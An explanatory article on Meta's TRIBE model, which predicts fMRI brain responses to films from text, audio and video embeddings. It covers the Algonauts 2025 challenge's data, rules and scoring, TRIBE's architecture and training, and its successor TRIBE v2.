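# Meta's TRIBE brain encoding model, the Algonauts 2025 challenge and TRIBE v2

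## What is a brain encoding model?

A brain encoding model is a computer model that predicts how a person's brain will respond to something they see or hear. TRIBE, short for TRImodal Brain Encoder, is one such model from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. It takes a film's pictures, soundtrack and dialogue and predicts how activity rises and falls across the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, while a person watches the film in a scanner. In July 2025, TRIBE took first place among 263 teams in the Algonauts 2025 challenge, an open contest in predicting brain responses to films. In March 2026, Meta released a larger successor, TRIBE v2.

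A decoding model does the reverse of an encoding model such as TRIBE, using brain activity to estimate the words a person heard or the picture they saw.

Neuroscientists use encoding models mainly to find out what kinds of information different parts of the brain carry. *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework*, a guide from the Gallant Lab, which helped develop the method, treats each description of a stimulus as a hypothesis. A researcher might describe a video by the amount of motion in each part of the screen, or by the kinds of objects in the scene. If the motion description predicts a brain area's activity, that area carries some of the same information. Gifford, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*, which announced the contest, caution that better prediction does not by itself give a better explanation of the brain, though it helps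 researchers choose between explanations.

### What fMRI records

The brain data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Neurons have no reserves of sugar or oxygen, so a burst of firing brings fresh blood to the area to supply both. Oxygenated and deoxygenated blood have slightly different magnetic properties, and the scanner detects the changing balance between them, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

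Blood flow changes far more slowly than neurons fire. The BOLD response to a brief event builds up over several seconds, peaks about five seconds after the event began and then fades. Responses to events a second or two apart therefore overlap, and fMRI cannot show the millisecond-by-millisecond activity of neurons. Any encoding model has to account for the lag, because each brain image mostly reflects what was on the screen several seconds earlier.

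The scanner takes an image of the whole brain at a fixed interval, called the repetition time or TR. In the Algonauts data the TR is 1.49 seconds, so a 15-minute recording yields about 600 images. The response to a line of dialogue peaks three or four images after the line.

Each image consists of hundreds of thousands of small cubes called voxels. In the challenge data, the voxels are averaged into 1,000 patches of cortex, or parcels, which leaves one series of numbers for each parcel in each person. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, expect this averaging to remove some noise, and it also reduces computation. However, a model working on parcels misses anything that happens in a spot much smaller than a parcel. Each parcel's signal is also scaled within each recording session to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a model has to predict when the signal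 goes up and down, but not its absolute level.

### Scoring a prediction

For each parcel there are now two series to compare, the measured signal and the predicted one. The usual measure of their agreement is the Pearson correlation, *r*. With measured values $m_t$, predicted values $p_t$ and their averages $\bar m$ and $\bar p$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (m_t-\bar m)(p_t-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (m_t-\bar m)^2 \; \sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2}}$$

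The top of the fraction is large when both series are above or below their averages at the same moments. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the size of the swings, so *r* always lies between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the prediction rises and falls in exact proportion to the measurement, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Here is an invented example with five brain images. The measured values average 2 and the predicted values average 0.5.

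| Image | Measured | Predicted | Measured − 2 | Predicted − 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The products add up to 0.8. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the measured series and 0.1 for the predicted one, and the square root of 10 × 0.1 is 1, so *r* = 0.8 / 1 = 0.8. The prediction's swings are much too small, but this doesn't lower *r*, because correlation ignores scale.

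Correlation is sensitive to timing. If a prediction is the measured series moved one image earlier (3, 4, 2, 0, 1), its shape is nearly perfect, but *r* is only 0.3. A prediction of 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 peaks correctly at the third image but gets little else right, and its *r* is 0.2. Over five images, a correlation of 0.2 could easily be luck, but over the about 24,000 images recorded during a ten-hour season of television, it can reflect a real relationship.

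The Algonauts organisers compute *r* for every parcel in every person and average the results into a single number, which d'Ascoli and colleagues call the encoding score. Real scores are much closer to 0.2 than to 0.8, partly because the recordings contain noise that no model could predict.

### Embeddings and transformers

A model also needs the film as numbers, so researchers convert it into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sound or a stretch of video, and similar things get similar lists. Raw pixel values work poorly because two shots of the same face may have hardly a pixel in common.

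Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016), in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, made word embeddings by counting nearby words. They took 985 common English words, such as "above", "worry" and "mother", and counted how often each word in their vocabulary appeared within 15 words of each of the 985 in a huge collection of books, Wikipedia pages and Reddit comments. After rescaling, every word had a list of 985 numbers. The lists for "month" and "week" correlate at 0.74, because the two words tend to appear near the same words, while those for "month" and "tall" correlate at −0.22.

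Neural networks produce embeddings as a by-product of other work. A network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and researchers can use the list from any layer as an embedding. The network is usually pretrained, meaning it has already been trained on a large general task such as predicting the next word of a text. Embeddings from the middle of a language network improve on counts because they depend on context. For example, the word "bank" gets a different list after "river" than after "savings".

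Most current language networks are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of embeddings, one for each word or time step. At every layer, it updates each step's embedding using a weighted mix of the other steps it has access to. The weights depend on what the sequence contains, so for a pronoun, a name forty words earlier can get a large weight and the word next to it almost none. After several layers, one step's embedding can carry information from the whole sequence. The same design works for sound, video and any other time series.

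### The standard recipe before 2025

To build most encoding models before TRIBE, researchers scanned people while they watched or listened to something, passed the same material through a pretrained network and took the embeddings from one or more layers. They then fitted a linear map from the embeddings to the brain data. A linear map predicts the signal as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and fitting it means finding the weights.

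To deal with the lag, researchers commonly give the regression several delayed copies of the embeddings. Huth and colleagues used delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. Each voxel gets its own weight for each number in the embeddings at each delay, so the model can fit a different time course of blood flow in each voxel.

This makes for a lot of weights. Huth and colleagues had 1,026 numbers to describe each moment of a story, the 985 for meaning plus some for simple properties such as the rate of speech. With four delays that came to 4,104 weights per voxel, and they had only 3,737 brain images to fit them on. With more weights than images, ordinary regression can match the training data perfectly, noise included, and then fail on anything new. The standard remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. If $f_{tj}$ is the *j*-th number describing the stimulus at image *t*,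 ridge regression picks the weights $w_j$ that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_t \Big(m_t - \sum_j w_j f_{tj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The first part is the prediction error and the second is the penalty. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. Researchers choose λ by setting aside part of the training data and seeing which value gives the best predictions for it. The final test uses material not used in the fitting, in this case a new ten-minute story.

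Three studies gave researchers reason to expect this to work. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 neural sites in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains while the animals looked at 5,760 pictures of objects. They compared thousands of artificial networks and found that those better at recognising objects also tended to predict the neural responses better. They built their best network for object recognition, without fitting it to brain data. Through a linear map, it accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variation in the responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. A hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels predicted the responses significantly less well, so knowing an object's category was not enough to match the network.

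Huth and colleagues used the approach to study how the human brain represents meaning. Seven people listened to more than two hours of spoken stories, and the word-count embeddings predicted their responses to a new story across broad regions of the cortex.

Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, then ran the same kind of test on language transformers. King is also an author of TRIBE. The brain data came from 102 people who had read isolated Dutch sentences. The better a network was at predicting words from their context, the better its embeddings tended to predict brain responses, and the middle layers did best. However, untrained networks with random weights also scored above chance, and the very best word predictors scored somewhat lower than slightly weaker ones. The raw correlations were tiny, at 0.048 for fMRI with a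 middle layer. But predicting one person's responses from everyone else's reached only 0.060, so most of the shortfall from 1 came from noisy data.

By 2025 this method was routine enough that the Algonauts organisers used it as their baseline. Their linear model scored 0.20 on episodes of *Friends*, the series that made up most of the training material, and 0.09 on other kinds of films.

### Three limits

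d'Ascoli and colleagues set out to remove three limits of this recipe.

One is the linear map, which assumes that the brain's representation is a reweighted copy of the network's. They consider this unlikely. A weighted sum can add the effect of a voice to the effect of a face, but it cannot make the response to the voice depend on whether the face is on screen unless the embeddings already contain that combination. Linear maps still have an advantage. When one succeeds, the embeddings must already have contained the information in an accessible form. A powerful nonlinear map could compute some of that information from the embeddings, so its success would be harder to credit to them. This matters a good deal for comparing theories of the brain, and much less for winning a prediction contest.

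Another limit is that researchers usually fit a separate model for each person. This is the safe choice because brains differ in their layout and responses, and the Gallant Lab's method even fits a separate model for each voxel. But it means that what researchers learn from one person's data about how brains respond to speech doesn't help them model the next person. Huth and colleagues combined their seven participants into a single atlas, but only after fitting each of them separately.

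The last is that most models handled a single modality, or kind of input, such as text, sound or pictures. Such a model cannot show how the brain combines what it sees with what it hears. d'Ascoli and colleagues cite evidence that the senses influence one another even in the primary sensory areas, where signals from the eyes and ears first reach the cortex. The organisers' baseline did use visual, audio and language features together, but it could only add up their effects.

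Earlier work had overcome some of these limits, but not all three together. Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven in 2017, and Omar Chehab and colleagues in 2021, replaced the linear map with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. Chehab and colleagues also avoided training a separate model for each person. Both groups used only one modality. Others, including Dota Tianai Dong and Mariya Toneva in 2023, took embeddings from networks that combine vision and language, and these models did better than single-modality ones. These studies still used a linear map for the last step.

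d'Ascoli and colleagues see two problems with borrowing the combination from a ready-made multimodal network. Most such networks handled only still images and text, and they tended to lag behind the best specialised ones. The more basic problem is that a network may combine sight and sound quite differently from the way a brain does. They chose instead to take embeddings from three separate pretrained networks, one each for text, audio and video, and to train a transformer on the brain recordings of all four people in the challenge data to learn how the three fit together.

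## What did the Algonauts 2025 challenge ask teams to do?

Teams in the Algonauts 2025 challenge had to predict the brain activity of four people watching films and television. The organisers gave them 65 hours of material with the matching brain recordings to train on. For the test material, the organisers released the films but withheld the recordings. Teams uploaded their predicted signals, and a program compared these with the real ones. The prize went to the team with the best predictions for six films and programmes whose titles the organisers kept secret until the final week.

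### The Algonauts Project

The Algonauts Project has held a contest every two years since 2019 to bring neuroscientists and AI researchers together. The organizers of the fourth contest, in 2025, came from the Freie Universität Berlin, Goethe University Frankfurt, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Montreal group that recorded the data (The Algonauts Project, 2025).

The earlier contests each used a single modality. In 2019, teams predicted responses to still images. In 2021, the organisers moved to short videos and responses from the whole brain (*The Algonauts Project 2021 Challenge*, 2021). In 2023, they returned to photographs of natural scenes (Gifford, Lahner and colleagues, *The Algonauts Project 2023 Challenge*, 2023). The 2023 data came from eight people and covered only the parts of the visual cortex that responded most strongly to pictures. For each person, teams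 had between 8,779 and 9,841 images for training and a few hundred for the test.

In 2025 the organisers switched to long films with sound and dialogue. They provided almost 80 hours of recordings per person, more than in any earlier contest. For the first time, they chose the winner by performance on kinds of material not found in the training data.

### The recordings

The data come from the Courtois Project on Neuronal Modelling, or CNeuroMod. *CNeuroMod Data Collection Complete* (Boyle, Pinsard and Bellec, 2025) describes five years of scanning that produced about 200 hours of fMRI for each of six people. The participants were aged 31 to 47 when they joined in 2018. In the scanner they watched films, listened to stories, did memory tests and played video games such as *Super Mario*.

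Four of the six agreed to let anyone use their data without restriction, and the challenge used those four, who appear in the results as subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5. In *VIBE*, Schad, Dixit and colleagues (2025), whose team came second, attribute the missing number to poor data quality. But Gifford and colleagues mention only consent in the documentation they supplied with the data.

The training material consisted of:

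- 55 hours of *Friends*, covering every episode of seasons 1 to 6
- 10 hours from four films: *The Bourne Supremacy*, *Hidden Figures*, *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the BBC nature documentary *Life*

The scanner took one brain image every 1.49 seconds, so 65 hours comes to about 157,000 images per person, about 40 times as many as Huth and colleagues used to fit their model of spoken stories. Participants watched the episodes in segments of about 12 minutes, and only a few segments are missing. They saw *Life* and *Hidden Figures* twice, so researchers can check how much a person's response to the same film varies between viewings.

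Teams received the video with its soundtrack and a transcript of the dialogue. The transcript was cut into 1.49-second pieces to match the brain images and gave the start time and duration of every word.

This is a lot of data, but it comes from only four people, who also provided the test recordings. The contest therefore measured how well a model predicts brain responses to new films, but not how well it predicts responses in new viewers. About 85% of the material comes from one sitcom, in which the same main characters talk in the same few rooms.

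### Six months of practice and one week that counted

The model building phase ran from 6 January to 6 July 2025. Teams could download all ten hours of *Friends* season 7, but not the brain responses to it. They uploaded their predictions of those responses to Codabench, a website that hosts such contests, and a public leaderboard showed their scores. Unlimited submissions were convenient for development, but a team that keeps every change that raises its score will gradually fit its model to the test.

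The model selection phase ran from 6 to 13 July, and it alone decided the winner. The organisers released two hours of new films and programmes, and each team could submit predictions at most ten times. The rules disqualified any team that opened extra accounts to get more attempts. Scholz, Bagga and colleagues (2025) report in *Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks* that they came tenth out of 27 submissions in this phase. D'Ascoli and colleagues count 263 teams in the challenge, so most teams seem not to have taken part in this phase.

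Even this week was not fully blind, because Codabench showed teams a separate score for each film and each person. The fourth-placed team noticed that it could combine its best predictions for each film from different submissions. *Predicting Brain Responses to Natural Movies with Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this would have raised the team's score by 0.002, but the team ran out of time to submit it. The rules allowed this, though the team concedes that it partly defeats the purpose of looking for one model that works on everything.

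Teams could use any model, trained on any data except the recorded brain responses to the test material. They could therefore build on large pretrained networks and average as many models as they could train.

The organisers were stricter about openness. To be eligible for a prize, a team had to post a report of roughly four to eight pages on a preprint server, and the top three also had to publish their code. Other teams could keep their methods private. The fifth-placed team released no report, according to *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025).

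The report deadline was 25 July, and the top three teams were invited to speak at a conference in Amsterdam in August. The prizes totalled €17,000. The winner's share was €7,500 plus up to €1,500 for travel and registration, according to *The Algonauts 2025 Challenge is Now Online!* (2025).

### Why the organisers used unfamiliar films

Researchers usually test a brain model on material much like its training data, which Gifford and colleagues call a blind spot. If a model predicts responses to *Friends* well but responses to everything else badly, conclusions about the brain drawn from it may not hold outside *Friends*.

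They also expected unfamiliar films to reveal differences between models that look equally good on familiar ones. This happened in the contest, where Schad and colleagues led on season 7 but finished second on the new films.

Comparing scores across films was also meant to show what kinds of material the models cannot handle. It can show this only roughly, because most of the six test items differ from the training data in several ways at once. A low score on a silent black-and-white comedy could be due to the lack of speech, the lack of colour or the style of acting.

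### The six test items

| Item | What it is | How it differs from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| *Pulp Fiction* | American crime film | Very little: it is live action in English, like most of the training data |
| *Planet Earth* | BBC nature documentary | No human characters or conversations, although *Life* is of the same kind |
| *Princess Mononoke* | Japanese fantasy film | Animated |
| *World of Tomorrow* | Science-fiction short | Animated, with stick figures |
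| *Passe-partout* | Children's television series from Quebec | In French |
| *The Pawnshop* | Charlie Chaplin comedy from 1916 | Silent film in black and white, with no spoken dialogue |

The out-of-distribution videos thus differ from the training data to varying degrees. TRIBE scored highest on *Pulp Fiction* and lowest on the Chaplin film, as one would expect. But it scored lower on *Planet Earth* than on *Passe-partout*, even though its training data included a nature documentary and no French.

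The Chaplin film came without a transcript, though most teams' models were built to use one. Schad and colleagues fed their language network blank space. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues first used a dummy transcript that contained only time stamps. They then tried a model without the embeddings from their text-only language network and left *Life* out of its training data. The score on the film rose for two participants and fell slightly for the other two, and the average rose from 0.175 to 0.180. Because they made both changes at once, it isn't clear which one helped.

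For *Passe-partout*, Schad and colleagues added embeddings from a network designed to represent a sentence's meaning the same way in any language. The change of language was probably a bigger obstacle for the models than for the viewers. Of the six CNeuroMod participants, three are native French speakers, two are bilingual and one is a native English speaker, so at least three of the four people in the challenge were native French speakers or bilingual.

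### The scoring rule

The scoring program first computed the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured signal, separately for every parcel, film and person. It then averaged these correlations across parcels, then across films and finally across people. If $r_{s,f,p}$ is the correlation for person *s*, film *f* and parcel *p*, the final score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\left[\frac{1}{6}\sum_{f=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{p=1}^{1000} r_{s,f,p}\right)\right]$$

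The innermost sum gives one number per film for each person, and the middle sum gives one number per person. The score averages 24,000 correlations.

Every film has the same weight, regardless of its length. If a team raises its score for one of the six films by 0.03 in all four people, its final score rises by 0.03 / 6 = 0.005. Every parcel also has the same weight, including parcels in areas that hardly respond to films, which lower every team's average.

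For *Friends* season 7, the program computed a single correlation across all episodes for each parcel and person, so it only had to average across parcels and then people.

Scores from 2025 cannot be compared with those from 2023. In 2023, the organisers squared each correlation and divided it by the noise ceiling, which is the most any model could achieve given the noise in the recordings. They reported the average as a percentage, and their simple baseline model scored 40.48%. In 2025, they used the original correlations, uncorrected for noise, and included the whole cortex. Both choices produce much smaller numbers.

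### The baseline

The organisers published their linear baseline model as a starting point for teams, along with its embeddings from three pretrained networks and the code for fitting it. Schad and colleagues report that the baseline scored 0.20328 on season 7 and 0.08952 on the six new items.

The baseline therefore scored 56% lower on the new films than on *Friends*. Some of this drop is expected from a model trained mostly on one sitcom. However, the two tests also used different recordings, and any model would have scored lower on the new films if the responses to them were weaker or noisier. We cannot tell from the drop alone how much each explanation contributed.

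### After the contest

Codabench has kept both tests open since 13 July 2025 as a permanent public benchmark, with separate leaderboards for season 7 and the six other items. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest mean score on the out-of-distribution leaderboard as of 10 November 2026.

Later entries like this one come from developers who know the films in advance and can submit as often as they like. They have far more opportunity than teams had during the contest week to adjust a model to these particular two hours, so a new top score is weaker evidence that a model will work on other films than the same score would have been in July 2025.

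The Algonauts Project has since announced a 2027 contest, again with CNeuroMod, in which teams will predict brain activity while people play video games. It is due to open at the end of 2026. Players make decisions and learn as they go, so a model will have to account for the player's behaviour as well as what is on the screen.

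## How does TRIBE turn a film into a prediction of brain activity?

A TRIBE model works on 149 seconds of film at a time, the time it takes to record 100 brain images. Three pretrained networks turn the dialogue, soundtrack and pictures into embeddings. A transformer then combines the three streams, and a final layer specific to each person converts the result into a predicted signal for each of the 1,000 parcels. Only the parts after the pretrained networks learn from brain recordings.

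The contest entry averaged the predictions of 1,000 such models with varying settings. The settings below are d'Ascoli and colleagues' base values. Suppose that one minute into a stretch of *Friends*, a character walks into the café and says "Hi, Rachel".

### Text: each word with the 1,024 words before it

The text network is Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta with about three billion weights. TRIBE uses it to compute an embedding for each word in the transcript. For the word "Rachel", TRIBE passes the 1,024 preceding words through Llama, followed by "Rachel" itself, and keeps only the embedding of "Rachel". If Llama splits a word into several pieces, called tokens, TRIBE averages their embeddings.

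At 150 words a minute, 1,024 words are almost seven minutes of speech, so the embedding of "Rachel" can reflect a quarrel several scenes earlier, long before the 149-second window began.

To align the words with the film, TRIBE divides the film into half-second steps and uses the start times and durations in the challenge transcript to find the words that overlap each step. It then adds up their embeddings. If "Hi" lasts from 60.1 to 60.3 seconds and "Rachel" from 60.3 to 60.8, the step from 60.0 to 60.5 gets the sum of both embeddings and the next step gets only the embedding of "Rachel". A step in which nobody speaks gets zeros. Because TRIBE adds the embeddings instead of averaging them, fast speech tends to give larger numbers than slow speech, so the text stream carries some information about speech rate.

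### Audio: 60 seconds at a time

The audio network is Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, which was trained on unlabeled speech recordings. TRIBE cuts the soundtrack into 60-second chunks and passes each one through the network, which produces 50 embeddings per second of audio. TRIBE then reduces these to two per second to match the text.

The soundtrack contains sounds the transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice, music and the studio audience's laughter. A network trained on speech will probably represent the voices better than the music.

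### Video: four seconds, averaged over the picture

The video network is the "gigantic" version of V-JEPA 2, another Meta model, which learned by predicting missing parts of videos. For each half-second step, TRIBE gives it 64 frames from the preceding four seconds, or 16 frames per second. Successive clips overlap by three and a half seconds. The 65 hours of training material come to 468,000 clips and about 30 million frames, counting repeated frames.

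V-JEPA 2 divides each clip into small patches and produces an embedding for every patch. TRIBE averages these embeddings into one for that time step. According to d'Ascoli and colleagues, the data would otherwise have been too large to handle.

Averaging the patch embeddings loses most of the information about where things are in the picture. If a picture had only four patches, one showing a face and three showing a blank wall, moving the face from the top left to the bottom right would reorder the four embeddings but leave their average unchanged. In practice, some information about position probably survives, because V-JEPA 2 mixes information between patches, and a patch's embedding may contain some trace of its surroundings.

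This should reduce prediction accuracy most in the early visual areas, the first parts of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. These areas are laid out like a map of the visual field, with neighbouring points represented by neighbouring spots on the cortex. A spot that represents the upper left responds almost only to what appears there. To predict its activity, a model needs information about that part of the view, which the averaged embedding mostly lacks. d'Ascoli and colleagues expected lower scores in these areas for this reason. The effect should be much smaller in areas that respond to a face almost wherever it appears.

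Keeping the positions would only partly solve the problem, because the map is relative to where the viewer is looking. When the eyes move, the same object on the screen activates a different spot, and TRIBE is not given data on where each person was looking.

### Which layers to keep

Each of the three networks has dozens of layers, and each layer produces a different embedding of the same word, sound or clip. Early layers tend to stay close to the raw input, while later ones represent more abstract properties. Using every layer would multiply the amount of data, so TRIBE keeps only two averages per network, one over the third quarter of the layers and one over the last quarter.

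d'Ascoli and colleagues say that they grouped layers to retain both low-level and high-level information. However, the base setting drops the first half of every network, where most of the low-level information would be. In the revised version of their paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, d'Ascoli and colleagues report that deeper layers gave better predictions in the associative cortices, the regions that combine information from several senses. Some of the 1,000 models in the contest entry did include the early layers.

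In *MIRAGE*, Gocke, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf (2026) object to fixed groups of this kind because different brain regions may match different depths of a network. Their model learns how much weight to give each layer. It uses embeddings from Qwen3-Omni, a single 48-layer network that handles text, sound and video. After training, the first ten or so layers had little weight. The weights for video were concentrated around layers 25 to 30, just past the halfway point, and those for text extended to about layer 40. This fits d'Ascoli and colleagues' decision to start halfway, though the useful layers could be elsewhere in a different network.

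### Joining the three streams

TRIBE places the two layer averages side by side, which gives 6,144 numbers per step for text, 2,048 for audio and 2,816 for video. A separate linear layer for each modality then reduces these to 1,024 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the inputs, with weights learned during training. Layer normalisation rescales the results so that a modality with larger numbers doesn't dominate the others.

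TRIBE then joins the three sets of 1,024 numbers end to end into one list of 3,072 for each half-second. For the step in which the character says "Hi, Rachel", the first third of the list might represent the words, the second the voice and the last the café on screen. So far the modalities have not affected one another.

Before the transformer, TRIBE adds two more learned lists of 3,072 numbers to each step:

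- The position embedding depends on where the step comes in the window. A transformer's attention has no built-in sense of order, and without this addition it could not tell a line spoken five seconds ago from one spoken a minute ago.
- The subject embedding depends on whose brain activity the model is predicting. It allows the transformer to treat the same film somewhat differently for each of the four people.

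### The transformer

The transformer has eight layers, each with eight attention heads. A head computes how much each step should draw on every other step. It first turns the 3,072 numbers at step *i* into three shorter lists by means of learned weights. These are a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The share of attention that step *i* gives to step *j*, and the resulting output, are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

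Here *d* is the length of the query. Each step gives larger shares to the steps whose keys more closely match its query, and its shares add up to 1. A window has 298 steps, so each head computes 298 × 298 = 88,804 shares. The eight heads have separate weights, so one can concentrate on the last few seconds while another gathers information from the whole window.

After attention, each layer passes every step through a small nonlinear network. This lets the modalities interact, so the predicted response to a voice can depend on whether the speaker's face is on screen.

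Attention also helps the model account for the delay in blood flow. Huth and colleagues used a few fixed delays, but a TRIBE model can learn which moments of the film matter for each prediction. The researchers help it by shifting the brain data by five seconds relative to the film, as they explain in the revised paper. For example, the model predicts the brain images from 10:00 to 12:29 using the film from 9:55 to 12:24. D'Ascoli and colleagues also found that attention was strongest at 5 to 10 seconds from the current moment, in line with the delay in the BOLD signal.

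### From 298 steps to 100 brain images

TRIBE divides the film into two steps per second, but the scanner takes an image every 1.49 seconds. A window of 100 images therefore lasts 149 seconds and contains 298 steps. After the transformer, a pooling layer averages roughly three neighbouring steps for each image, which leaves 100 lists of 3,072 numbers.

d'Ascoli and colleagues tried other step rates and window lengths, and these gave the best results. A 15-minute recording of about 600 images takes six windows.

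### One output layer for each person

The last step is a linear map, as in the standard recipe. For person *s*, the predicted signal in parcel *p* at image *t* is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers $h_{t,k}$ that come out of the pooling layer:

$$\hat m_{s,t,p} = \sum_{k=1}^{3072} W_{s,p,k}\, h_{t,k}$$

The model uses a separate set of weights *W* to predict each person's brain activity. Each set has 3,072 × 1,000 weights, or about 3 million, so there are about 12 million for all four people.

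The four people share every part of the model except the output layers and the small subject embeddings. The revised paper puts the total at 980 million trainable weights, so almost 99% of them are shared. When the model learns from one person's recordings how to combine a voice with a face, its predictions for the other three can improve too. The separate output layers allow for possible differences in how the same parcel responds in different brains.

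The model has no output layer for anyone beyond the four participants, so it can't predict their brain activity. The contest didn't require predictions for new people, but TRIBE v2 later added a way to make them.

The whole calculation for one window looks like this:

| Stage | Steps or images | Numbers for each |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings, two layer groups | 298 | 6,144 |
| Audio embeddings, two layer groups | 298 | 2,048 |
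| Video embeddings, two layer groups | 298 | 2,816 |
| Each modality after its linear layer | 298 | 1,024 |
| Three modalities joined | 298 | 3,072 |
| After the transformer | 298 | 3,072 |
| After pooling | 100 | 3,072 |
| After the person's output layer | 100 | 1,000 |

### Conflicting embedding sizes

These sizes differ from those in the original paper. In the text of the July 2025 version, d'Ascoli and colleagues give the width of a Llama embedding as 2,048 and that of a V-JEPA 2 embedding as 1,280, but in the diagram of the model they give 3,072 and 1,408.

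It is therefore unclear which language model they used. Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion weights, has a width of 2,048, while the 3B model has a width of 3,072. The paper's list of licences also links its entry for Llama-3.2-3B to the licence of the 1B model. Similarly, 1,280 is the width of a smaller version of V-JEPA 2.

The evidence strongly suggests that TRIBE used the larger models. The paper names Llama-3.2-3B in both its method description and its table of settings. The setup instructions in Facebook Research's *algonauts-2025*, the code Meta released for TRIBE, include getting access to Llama-3.2-3B and do not mention the 1B model. The revised paper gives 3,072 and 1,408 in the text as well. The smaller numbers are probably left over from an earlier version of the model or a writing error. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) nevertheless repeat both in the TRIBE v2 paper,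 *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*.

The discrepancy matters to anyone rebuilding the model, but it doesn't affect the later stages. The linear layer converts each modality to 1,024 numbers, whatever the width of its input.

### Information from later in the film

When TRIBE predicts brain activity at a given moment, it can use parts of the film that come later. A viewer's brain can respond only to what the viewer has already seen and heard, though it may also anticipate what comes next.

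The text and video embeddings contain information only about the past. Llama processes each word together with the words before it, and each video embedding comes from the preceding four seconds. The audio embeddings also contain information about the future, because Wav2Vec-BERT processes a whole 60-second chunk at once. The amount of past and future sound available to an embedding depends on its place in the chunk. For example, an embedding five seconds in can draw on five seconds of earlier sound and 55 seconds of later sound.

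The transformer then merges the streams. It is an encoder, so each time step can draw on all the others in the window, including later ones. The prediction for the moment before "Hi, Rachel" can therefore depend on the greeting, the reply and a picture from a minute later.

The contest rules allowed this, since teams had the complete test films. Using later parts of the film may also improve predictions, for instance by clarifying what an ambiguous sound was. But it means that TRIBE does not simulate a brain receiving a film moment by moment. The design also could not run on live video without changes, because the end of each window has to be available before the model can predict brain activity at the beginning.

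### Training

d'Ascoli and colleagues kept Llama, Wav2Vec-BERT and V-JEPA 2 frozen, so training on brain data did not change any of their weights. This saved a great deal of computation. The three networks had to process the films only once, and the team stored the embeddings for all later training. Processing took 24 hours on 128 V100s, a type of graphics chip for data centres, or about 3,000 chip-hours. Training a model on the stored embeddings then took 24 hours on a single chip. At that price the team could afford to train a large number of models.

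In the TRIBE v2 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues add that freezing the networks makes the model robust to unfamiliar material, and they cite TRIBE's contest result as a demonstration. The idea is plausible, since Llama and the other networks learned from far more varied material than *Friends*, and retraining them on a sitcom could have narrowed what they represent. However, the contest result can't show that freezing helped without a comparison with a version of TRIBE whose networks were not frozen.

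The team set aside 10% of the recording sessions to check progress during training, and they held out the same videos for all four people. Otherwise the shared transformer could have learned from one person's response to an episode and then been tested on another person's response to it, which would have overstated how well the model predicts responses to new videos.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error between the measured signal *m* and the predicted signal $\hat m$:

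$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{100 \times 1000}\sum_{t=1}^{100}\sum_{p=1}^{1000}\left(m_{t,p}-\hat m_{t,p}\right)^2$$

The contest, however, scored correlation. The two measures are closely related. Suppose that the measured and predicted signals in a parcel both average zero, that the measured signal has a standard deviation of 1 and that the predicted one has a standard deviation of σ. The mean squared error is then

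$$1 - 2r\sigma + \sigma^2$$

where *r* is their correlation. This is smallest when σ = *r*, and the error is then 1 − *r*². A model that gets the size of its swings right can therefore reduce its error further only by raising the correlation. With *r* = 0.3, the error is 0.91, compared with 1 for a flat line at zero. Most of the error remains even in a good model, and the predicted swings are much smaller than the measured ones.

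But the two measures weight parcels differently. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the error by 0.11, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces it by only 0.03. Both improvements add the same amount to the contest score, so training on squared error favours parcels that are already easy to predict. Some of the models in the contest entry used correlation as the loss instead.

The model goes through the training data up to 15 times, in batches of 16 windows. If the windows do not overlap, there are about 5,700 of them across the four people, or around 350 updates per pass and up to 5,300 in all. After each batch, an algorithm called AdamW adjusts each weight, with a step size that depends on how that weight's recent updates have varied. The overall step size, or learning rate, rises to 0.0001 during the first tenth of training and then gradually falls. The team also shifts the start of each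 window by a random amount, with a setting of 10 seconds, so that a scene does not always come at the same point in the window.

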